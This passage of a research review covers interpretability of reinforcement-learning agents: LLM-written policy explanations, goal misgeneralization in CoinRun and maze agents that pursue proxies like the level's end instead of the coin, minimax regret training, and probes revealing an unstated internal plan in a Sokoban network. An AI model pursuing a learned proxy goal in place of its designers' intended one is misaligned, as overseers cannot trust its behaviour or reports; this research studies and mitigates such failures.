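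Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, fit a decision tree to the policy, much as VIPER does. For any single move, they trace the decision path, the list of tests that led from the top of the tree to that action. A simple template turns the path into text. A language model then receives a description of the task, a few worked examples, the path and the action, and writes an explanation in ordinary prose.

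To measure accuracy, the researchers needed agents whose strategy they already knew, so they wrote the policies themselves. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Under the Rescue policy, the agents deal with rubble and victims as they find them, while under the Search policy they explore every room first. In some situations both policies lead to the same next move, and an explanation based on common sense will probably be wrong about the policy half the time. An expert read 20 explanations for each condition and judged whether each identified the right strategy. The table shows the share of GPT-4's explanations that were correct in these ambiguous situations.

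| What the language model received about the policy | Rescue | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% |
| Sample of the agent's states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Nothing | 70% | 0% |

Without the path, the language model's default explanation was that an agent in a rescue task was trying to rescue someone. This was often right for one policy and always wrong for the other, so its success with Rescue was not evidence that the model had learned anything about the agent. The path supplied some of the missing information, but in the same Search situations the explanations identified the agent's particular goal only 35% of the time.

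The researchers also counted hallucinations, false statements that the model presents as fact. Explanations based on the decision path contained far fewer. Those based on samples of behaviour sometimes contained more than those written without either, apparently because the model wrote more cautiously when it had little information.

Twenty-nine people then tried to predict the agent's next move. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with a path-based explanation as with none, and 14 times as high as with an explanation based on samples of behaviour. This suggests that a poor explanation can be worse than none. Yet the participants showed no significant preference for the path-based version over the sample-based one. Some liked an explanation even though they admitted it did not fit what the agent was doing. Participants also could not tell which explanations contained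 hallucinations, so liking an explanation did not mean it was accurate.

### When the tree is a poor copy

These explanations all depend on the tree, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees they match the agent's actual process. Their test was also an easy one, because hand-written policies consist of rules, which suit a tree well. Learned networks can be harder to copy. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled ten trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 end points, already far too many for a person to follow. On simple tasks, the trees usually scored about as well as the networks. On a simulated running robot, the tree scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898, and on a walking robot 1,815 against 3,917. In one moon-landing task, the tree scored much higher than its network, 233 against 149, which is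 also a sign that the two policies differ.

Pruning can shrink a tree to a readable size. The most effective method that Ringer and Tokic tried removes the branches the policy visits least, runs the smaller tree and keeps the cut only if the reward has not fallen too far. A tree for balancing a pole kept its performance with six end points. In another version of the moon landing, a tree with 32 end points earned a reward of 206, compared with 237 for the full tree with 1,024. But this procedure checks only the reward, so a small tree may perform well without accurately describing the original policy.

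Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, raise a more practical difficulty. VIPER and similar methods need the original policy on hand throughout, to supply answers for each new situation. Their alternative learns from a fixed record and produces a linear policy, which weighs each input and adds up the results. A model that simple cannot copy everything, so they direct it towards the decisions that matter, using a quantity called the advantage:

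$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here Q(s, a) is the policy's expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is its expected return from that state overall. In the paper's example of financial trading, the choice between buying and waiting matters little on most days but a lot when prices jump, so that is when the simple policy should match the original. This is a sensible way to preserve performance, but an explanation based on the simple policy will contain little about the original's habits on quiet days.

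### Descriptions without a tree

Some methods don't use a simplified copy. In *SySLLM* (2025), Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir converted 50 runs of an agent in a small grid world into written captions and had a language model summarize the agent's overall policy. Six experts watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. On average, the model's summaries covered 81% of the experts' points, and the experts accepted 82% of the model's points. All of the experts rejected one statement, that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path", which may have been a hallucination.

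This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that the explanations are correct, because the experts and the language model had both seen only the agent's behaviour. In ordinary Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always at the same height, so both could write that the agent follows the ball when it actually follows the paddle.

In a separate study with 192 participants, about three quarters preferred the written summary to a video of selected moments. Several said the text explained why the agent acted as it did. But participants were no better at matching a summary to the right agent with text than with video.

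In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) went further and trained the explaining model by reinforcement learning. The model is given the situation but not the agent's decision, and writes out its reasoning. Other language models read that reasoning and estimate how likely each possible decision is. Another network learns to reproduce their estimates while smoothing out some of their errors. The more probable the agent's actual decision appears, the more reward the explaining model gets. On StarCraft battles and on multiple-choice questions answered by language models, this method beat other training methods by 2 to 18%, and human judges rated the explanations highly.

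The reward here measures whether a reader can predict the action, which is useful to anyone working alongside the agent, but not whether the explanation names the cause. For a Pong agent, "the ball is above the paddle, so it will move up" would earn nearly the maximum reward in every ordinary game, and training would reinforce that explanation. Only games in which the opponent doesn't follow the ball would reward the explaining model for mentioning the opponent.

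## Coin and maze agents that learned a place instead of an object

Researchers found the Pong shortcut because they had built an agent whose decisions they could read. Experimenters can also create the ambiguity on purpose, by making two things coincide in every training level and then separating them to see which one the agent follows. Langosco, Koch and colleagues made the first experiments of this kind public in 2021 and reported them in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They took the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues.

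### A coin that was always on the right

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left edge of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different layouts, but always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, the agent still made its way skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

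The reward was correct, since the designers wanted the agent to collect coins. The training levels also varied a great deal, which is why the agent could cope with layouts it had never seen. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent would earn the same reward whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this kind of tie between goals "goal-environment ambiguity".

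Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent still got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. But a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. They attributed the small difference to the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

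Langosco and colleagues used a stricter comparison, how often an agent would run into a coin it could not see. Their agent missed the coin less often than such an agent would, so the coin probably had some influence on its movements.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often, and doing so in more levels helped further. But 2% of 100,000 levels is still 2,000, and the researchers knew which feature to vary.

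Armstrong and colleagues instead tried to settle the ambiguity after training. Their proprietary method compared the training levels with unrewarded recordings from 50 levels where the coin had moved, and produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person can choose between them by looking at a typical picture of each. After further training on the coin reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. That is a useful gain from a single human choice, but this agent, unlike the standard one, had also trained on levels with moved coins.

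### Mazes, gems and keys

In the first of two maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese at a random spot in a region around the corner, so that heading for the corner no longer always worked. These agents still headed for the corner unless the region was quite large. An agent can therefore learn a proxy even when the training reward slightly favours the intended goal.

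In the second maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a new place each time, so it could not rely on location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). This was a mistake only if the designers meant "collect lines" rather than "collect yellow things", and the reward did not distinguish between the two.

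In the third task, the agent used keys to open chests. Each chest used up one key, and only opened chests gave a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

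These results recurred across training runs with different random seeds, so they were not specific to one network. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent tends to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is simpler to detect or the agent encounters it more often. Keys are an example of the second case, because the agent needs a key to open each chest but can collect a key without opening a chest.

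### The value estimate and the moves disagree

All these agents learned by an actor-critic method, in which the network has two outputs. The actor chooses moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses that estimate to judge whether a move turned out better or worse than expected. A CoinRun agent can't describe its aim, so the critic's estimate is the closest thing to a statement of what the agent values.

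The critic's estimate does not match the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues recorded the estimate for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. It was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, so an agent following the critic would have stayed there. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

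The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. Neither is the same as seeking the coin, but all three coincided in training. Anyone who took the critic's output as a report of the agent's aim would have mispredicted its behaviour at the wall. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could pursue a proxy even if its critic had learned the correct values.

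### A definition, and why it is hard to use

To tell a wrong goal from an ordinary breakdown, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path. One is that a goal-seeking agent produced it. The other is that a "device" did, meaning a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action without aiming at anything. For a path τ, the two probabilities are:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

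The first sum runs over every reward R an agent might pursue, and the second over every candidate device d. The weight η is how plausible each reward or device is before anyone sees the path. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first formula than the second.

The researchers checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they had scripted. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

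| Scripted behaviour | Goal-seeking agent | Device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old location | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The definition sorts these cases correctly, but they were easy because each possible goal was a single square, which kept the list of candidates short. In CoinRun, a candidate reward could involve any feature of the screen, and nobody knows how to list all the candidates or weight them sensibly. Applying the definition also requires knowing how an agent pursuing each candidate would behave. One way to find out is to train an agent on each, but a single training run took about 30 hours on a GPU. The researchers never applied the definition to their own CoinRun agents, and judged those by watching them.

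The definition is also incomplete because it formally specifies what counts as goal-directed but not what counts as low reward, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out.

### Why a good average allows the wrong goal

Random coins in 2% of levels were enough for CoinRun, but that figure need not hold elsewhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out why rare levels may fail to correct an agent. They call a level distinguishing if a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still lose reward. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let L be the most that a proxy-following policy loses on any one of them. It loses nothing on the other levels, so:

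$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha L$$

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 of every 100 training levels. Then α is 0.01 and L is 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, while one that goes to the cheese averages 1. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it could produce either mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the mouse that goes to the corner gets no reward.

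Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that whenever α is no larger than the margin by which training may miss the optimum, some policy within that margin follows the proxy perfectly. A high average return therefore can't rule out such a policy. Whether training will find it depends on the network's inductive biases, which the theorem does not cover.

Their remedy is to train against a different quantity. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the gap between the best return possible on that level and the return the policy gets:

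$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax regret training searches for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. An adversary, a program that selects the training levels, keeps choosing those where the current policy has the most regret. Against the corner-seeking mouse, it would choose only levels with the cheese outside the corner. The mouse's regret on those levels is 1, however rare they are in the original mix, so its largest regret doesn't depend on α. The cheese-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 on every level.

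| | Mouse goes to the corner | Mouse goes to the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Average return when α = 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Worst-case regret | 1 | 0 |

A simpler adversary would choose the levels where the policy earns least, but this fails if some levels are impossible. If walls enclose the cheese, every policy earns 0, and the adversary can keep choosing such levels forever without teaching the mouse anything. An adversary that maximizes regret ignores these levels, because the best possible return is also 0 and so the regret is 0. When the researchers trained for worst-case return, they did not get a policy that was competent on any levels.

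### Where regret training worked and where it failed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds modelled on the earlier mazes. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, which was marked six times in the mouse's input to make it easier to learn. The third had keys and chests. Agents trained in the ordinary way on a fixed mix of levels followed the proxy unless enough of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. The threshold was about 10% of levels in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task.

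The two regret-based methods store and train on levels where the agent seems to have high regret. One stores only levels drawn from the ordinary mix, while the other also makes small edits to stored levels. When 1% of levels in the corner task were distinguishing, both methods produced mice that went for the cheese. When the researchers gave the editing method the exact regret of each level, it worked in all three tasks, even with only one distinguishing level in 100,000.

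Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible score on every level, which the researchers could work out for small mazes. Otherwise, the methods estimated regret by taking the highest score the agent had ever achieved on a level and subtracting its current average. This estimate is wrong when the agent has never done well on a level, because it treats the agent's best score so far as the best possible. In the key task, the agent rarely got high scores on distinguishing levels by chance, and the editing method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

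The simpler method also struggled when distinguishing levels were very rare, because it can't replay a level it has never drawn. When there were no distinguishing levels to draw, the editing method succeeded only if its edits could create some, for instance by moving the cheese. Even after successful training runs, the mouse still failed to collect the cheese in particular squares.

Unlike adding random coins, minimax regret doesn't require anyone to guess the proxy in advance, which is a large practical advantage. But it still requires a simulator that can produce levels that reveal the proxy, and a reward that is correct in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may well get the reward wrong in such unusual cases.

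### Goals learned one after another

Current AI systems usually go through several stages of training with different objectives. Brown and Young (2026) studied a small-scale version of this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again with a different object. They placed each of the 108 resulting agents in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs, and counted how often it reached each object first in 100 attempts.

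The agents chose fairly consistently between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in training had required this. The researchers used three quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating. These scores correctly predicted which object an agent favoured in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Agents often kept their goals from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained to reach a blue diamond in the first stage and a red cross in the second still favoured blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the earlier one also interfered with the later one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

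Brown and Young explain both effects with a small model of how training changes an agent's values. In its simplest form, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both equally until the total reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 1 and everything starts at 0:

| | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on the red diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
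| After further training on the red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After training on the red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Red already supplies half of what the second stage needs, so the cross gains little value. Nothing in the second stage lowers the value of diamonds, so that value persists. Psychologists who study animal conditioning call the first effect blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

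In the full model, some features can gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting object in the maze. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing that all outcomes are equally likely. A version based only on the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, which is good evidence that the earlier stage matters. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, at 0.153. Order had a clear effect when two goals shared a feature, but it accounted for little of the overall variation.

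In these mazes, shape usually guided the agents more than colour did, whereas the earlier agent had chosen the yellow gem over the red line. The two studies used different networks and images, and even within the new study the preference depended on the training object. The agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while the one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things. Using a general rule about shape and colour to predict what another agent will pursue would be unwise. Brown and Young also used only one type of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent.

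### Goals or habits

A set of scores can predict an agent's choices without showing that anything inside the agent corresponds to a goal. Some researchers, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, think it is reasonable to say that a system has a goal if doing so helps to explain and predict its behaviour. The comparison of agents with devices takes a similar approach. The opposing view is that the same behaviour can have too many explanations. An agent may fail to reach the cheese because it has a different goal, lacks the skill, or is wrong about where the cheese is.

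In the two best-known experiments, a simple habit explains the CoinRun agent's behaviour better than the maze agent's. Much of what the CoinRun agent does fits a habit of moving right and dealing with whatever is in the way. The maze agent can't rely on a fixed direction to reach the corner of an unfamiliar maze, because the route may first go left or down. It has to adapt its moves to the layout, and assuming that it aims for the corner predicts those moves much better than any simple habit would.

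Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for evidence inside the network. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, a grid written as text and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. An agent that had learned to go to a place, like the mouse that went to the corner, would have failed this test.

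The model did sometimes go for keys it didn't need. In mazes with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of its few wrong moves, 75% went towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Training on reward had taught Langosco and colleagues' agent to collect keys, but Arghal and colleagues suspect that the language model's tendency came from text, where keys in games usually mean progress.

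The researchers then tested whether the model's mistakes fit its own internal map of the grid. They trained a probe to decode the contents of each square from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. The decoded map was about 70 to 75% accurate, and imprecise about the positions of the model and the goal. For every move, they worked out the best action on both the decoded map and the real grid. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map.

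Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Some wrong moves will match the decoded map by chance, because a map with the goal in the wrong square makes different moves optimal. The model's moves also generally fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, which would be odd if the decoded map were an accurate copy of what the model was using. The researchers attribute this to the probe, which could place the goal in only one square even when the model's activity indicated several.

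To test whether the model uses the decoded information to choose its moves, the researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. In these preliminary tests, replacing the activity in a single layer at the positions where the probe had read the map did not change the moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it outputs a move. The tests therefore did not establish that the model used the goal information the probe had found.

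## A puzzle player that learned to plan without being told to

Researchers studying a much smaller network, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban, have got further than Arghal and colleagues. The network's designers had rewarded it only for solving puzzles, but the researchers found a plan in its memory. When they changed the plan, the network's moves changed too. They then worked out much of how the network builds the plan.

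### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until every box is on a target. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes on a 10 by 10 grid with walls around the edge.

Programs for such games often have a built-in planning algorithm that uses a model of the rules to simulate sequences of moves, then chooses the most promising one. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) left out both the model and the algorithm. They wanted a network that could learn "powerful but unspecified planning procedures" from reward alone.

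Each of the network's three layers has a memory made up of 32 grids of numbers, called channels, in which each position corresponds to a square of the level. The network updates the value at each position using the values for that square and its neighbours, which it combines using small sets of weights called kernels. It runs through its three layers three times before each move, and the memory carries over from one move to the next. Its only outputs are a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of the reward still to come.

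After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of ordinary test levels. Two networks whose structure imitated a planning algorithm solved 84% and 56%. The grid layout of the network's memory did make planning easier, though. A network with a similar memory but no grid layout solved only 74%.

### More computation, more solved levels

Guez and colleagues then blocked the agent's first few moves, so that the network kept computing while the board stayed the same. This raised the agent's success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. Extra time should help a planner but not a fixed set of reflexes.

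In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and found the same effect. The table shows the share of levels their copy solved.

| Levels | No extra steps | Six extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Medium | 76.6% | 81.3% |
| Hard | 42.8% | 49.7% |

In its failed attempts at levels that it later solved with extra time, the network put its first box on a target about four steps too early. The extra time apparently prevented greedy pushes that blocked the other boxes. But with extra time, the network also failed about 2% of the levels that it had solved without it.

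Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, so this was enough for them to say the network had many of the characteristics of a planner. But a complicated set of rules of thumb might behave the same way, and answering that objection required looking inside the network.

### Reading the plan with probes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on another copy of the network. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side. The correct answers depended on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could fill them in only after each game.

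A probe that read the memory at a single square did far better than one given the picture of the level at that square. Adding the memory at neighbouring squares helped very little, which suggests each part of the memory holds the plan for its own square. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when the network had extra time.

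To test whether the agent followed these routes, the researchers used the probes to write to the memory as well as read from it. A probe scores each possible answer k by multiplying the memory g at a square by a learned vector w_k. Adding that vector to the memory raises the score for that answer:

$$\text{score}_k = w_k \cdot g \qquad\qquad g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and a vector for the direction leading into the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer edited. When the edits targeted a box's route instead, they succeeded in 56% to 81% of levels. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in about 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels. This is strong evidence that the decoded routes guide the agent, but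 the tests covered only 200 specially designed levels of each kind.

In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on standard hard levels. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. The median solution to an ordinary level is 30 steps long, so the plan can cover a whole game. The 90% figure includes only pushes that took place, but a score that also penalizes false predictions was 86.4%. The arrows do not show the order in which the agent will move the boxes.

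### The plan in individual channels

A probe combines many values, some of which may correlate with the plan without being part of it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) were able to read the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels by eye and found that many each represent a single direction of movement. For example, a strong value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right from that square.

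The table shows the groups the researchers identified. The last column gives the share of trials in which editing a group's values made the agent switch to a move the researchers had chosen.

| What the channels hold | Number | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Future box movements | 20 | 86.3% |
| Future agent movements | 10 | 53.2% |
| Movements in several directions | 29 | not reported |
| Next move, on the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
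| Next move, spread across the board | 4 | 99.7% |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 | not reported |
| No clear meaning | 21 | not reported |

The highest figure is the weakest evidence of planning, because those four channels hold a move the network has already selected. The box channels are stronger evidence, since they hold pushes that may be many steps away. Editing them also succeeded slightly more often than editing through the earlier probe for box movements, which worked in 82.5% of trials. The agent channels scored low partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the trials also included cases where it was.

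The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. To test whether they store the plan, the researchers erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current picture. This cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

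Short-term path channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, and long-term path channels hold moves 10 to 50 steps away. When two boxes need to cross the same square in different directions, the long-term channel holds the second push until the first has happened. The second push then moves to the short-term channel.

### How the network builds a route

Suppose a box is two rows above and two columns to the left of its target, with open floor between them. In the finished plan below, each arrow marks a strong value in the channel for that direction.

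| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | box ↓ | | |
| Row 2 | ↓ | | |
| Row 3 | → | → | target |

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally short routes for pushing the box, one of which went right and then down, and traced how the network chose between them.

The network first detects the box and the target in the picture. It then strengthens values on a few squares next to the box, in directions the box could travel, and on a few squares next to the target, in directions a box could arrive from. These squares form the first segments of possible routes.

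Kernels then lengthen the segments one square at a time. In the down channel, one kernel copies a strong value to the square below, which extends a route forwards from the box. In the right channel, another kernel copies a strong value to the square on the left, which extends a route backwards from the target. The kernels therefore encode where a box ends up after each push, which is part of the rules of the game. Other kernels pass values between directions so that a route can turn a corner. These kernels are weaker, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them.

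Walls and targets add negative values that stop a segment from growing. If a wall filled row 3, column 1, it would add a negative value to the route down from the box. The extension kernels would carry that value back towards the box, weakening the route square by square until the other route could replace it.

The researchers tested this pruning on a larger level by changing the negative values at a wall to positive ones. The network then planned a route through the wall. In a test drawn from 512 levels, the same change prevented pruning in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels have other uses, including in the competition between routes.

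With no wall in the way, both routes reach the target and compete on the box's square. Each short-term channel there suppresses the channels for other directions, so a small lead quickly grows. The weights slightly favor down, which won within the first two moves. When the researchers removed the weights that make the two directions suppress each other, both routes remained active.

The agent's channels copy the winning route, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box, and add a path from the agent to the box. The next-move channels pick out the arrow on the agent's square. After the move, the new picture of the board erases that arrow.

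This account also helped the researchers repair a failure. The part of the network that builds routes can process a board of any size, but its output layers accept only 10 by 10 boards, so the researchers replaced them with a simple probe for the next move. On a 40 by 40 level, the values faded after 10 to 15 squares and the routes never met. Strengthening the weights that update the memory let the network solve the level.

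The paper's main text gives the multiplier as 1.4, but its appendix reports the success with 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4. Strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well than strengthening all the weights that update the memory. The repair supports the claim that fading values caused the failure, but is weaker evidence that only the identified kernels are involved.

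### Does this count as planning?

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and lets them guide its actions. The memory edits strongly support the first and third conditions. For the second, the researchers show examples in which the agent first forms a shorter route that is impossible, then replaces it with a longer one that works.

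In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each candidate plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. Their 2025 analysis shows that routes do compete, but through the strength of their signals.

A stronger signal can lead the network to choose the wrong route. In one test, the researchers put two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one, because the kernels for straight segments gave it a stronger signal. When the longer route had three squares left to fill and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

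The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the path channels do not appear to record a route's length. The network usually finds short routes because they need fewer extensions and so connect sooner. In ordinary levels, connecting early is a good proxy for being short.

The 2025 paper treats this mismatch as a harmless case of a learned goal that differs from the reward. It calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The evidence that the network has such a goal rests on interpreting signal strengths as values, and is much weaker than the evidence that it forms a plan.

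### Pacing to gain time

Before touching a box, the agent sometimes walks a few steps and returns to where it started. The detour does not help solve the puzzle, and each step reduces the agent's reward. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps.

The network updates its memory at every step, whatever the agent does, so walking in a cycle gives it more computation before a push that it cannot undo. The original network had no action for standing still. Finishing a level earns 10 points and a wasted step loses 0.1, so a few wasted steps can raise the total score if they prevent a mistake that makes the level impossible to finish.

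Two experiments support this explanation. When the researchers forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also replaced individual cycles with the same number of waiting steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps.

The decoded plans also improved faster during cycles than at comparable moments elsewhere, gaining 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60. That comparison is less convincing because plans at the start of a cycle scored lower on the same measure (51% compared with 68%), so they had more room to improve.

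The best evidence that training rewards pacing comes from new networks that could stand still. The researchers kept the penalty for moving at 0.1 and varied the penalty for standing still between 0.05 and 0.1. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agent did so instead of walking in cycles, while the total number of steps spent on the two stayed roughly constant. If the cycles had been only clumsiness, a smaller penalty for standing still should not have led the agent to replace them with waiting.

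Some cycles are probably accidental, as the researchers acknowledge. Once a level has become impossible, the agent also walks in cycles until time runs out, even though more computation can't help.

### What remains unexplained

The account of the network is incomplete. The 21 channels mentioned earlier have no clear meaning, and many kernels match the idealized pattern only loosely. The researchers cannot yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan.

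The researchers studied one network in depth and checked the results on four others trained from different random seeds. An automatic method found similar path channels and extension kernels in all four, and the pattern of competing directions in most of the networks. On the original network, the method's labels agreed only moderately with the researchers' own (73.7% on a score that penalizes both missed and false labels), so the replication is less certain than the main analysis.

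Networks with no memory between moves can also hold long plans. In the 2024 study, a probe on one such network predicted about 80% of moves 50 steps ahead. The network had to compute its plan from scratch at each move, so it couldn't pace to gain time.

All of these networks played on small grids, where a plan can be laid out on the same squares as the board. Plans may be less stable in other systems. In Arghal and colleagues' language model, internal activity represented longer plans before the model wrote out its reasoning, and mainly the next move afterwards.

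### A plan the agent cannot state

An outside observer can read an agent's plan much more easily if they know what to look for. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained general-purpose predictors to guess a Sokoban agent's next five moves. Access to the explicit plan of MuZero, a program with built-in planning, raised the share of fully correct guesses from 40% to 87%. The predictors improved only moderately when given the raw memory of the network that had learned to plan by itself. These agents had trained for just 25 million steps, so their plans may also have been less developed.

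AI systems can now do part of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it formed plans, without showing them the findings of Bush and colleagues. On average, the team recovered 8.33 of the 11 main findings. It was best at decoding the network's planned moves and weaker at showing that these plans caused behaviour, and it missed that the network builds routes from both ends.

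The agents had no web access, but their models might have learned about the original paper in training. Memory of the paper is unlikely to explain most of the result, because other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings.

Researchers can map pushes the Sokoban agent will make 50 steps later, but the agent has no output through which to state its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network estimates future reward roughly by counting the squares in its planned route. If so, the estimate reflects the plan's length but not where it leads.

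Adding a text output would not be enough to produce honest reports, because a reward for solving levels would not depend on the text's content. But the agent would at least have a plan to report.

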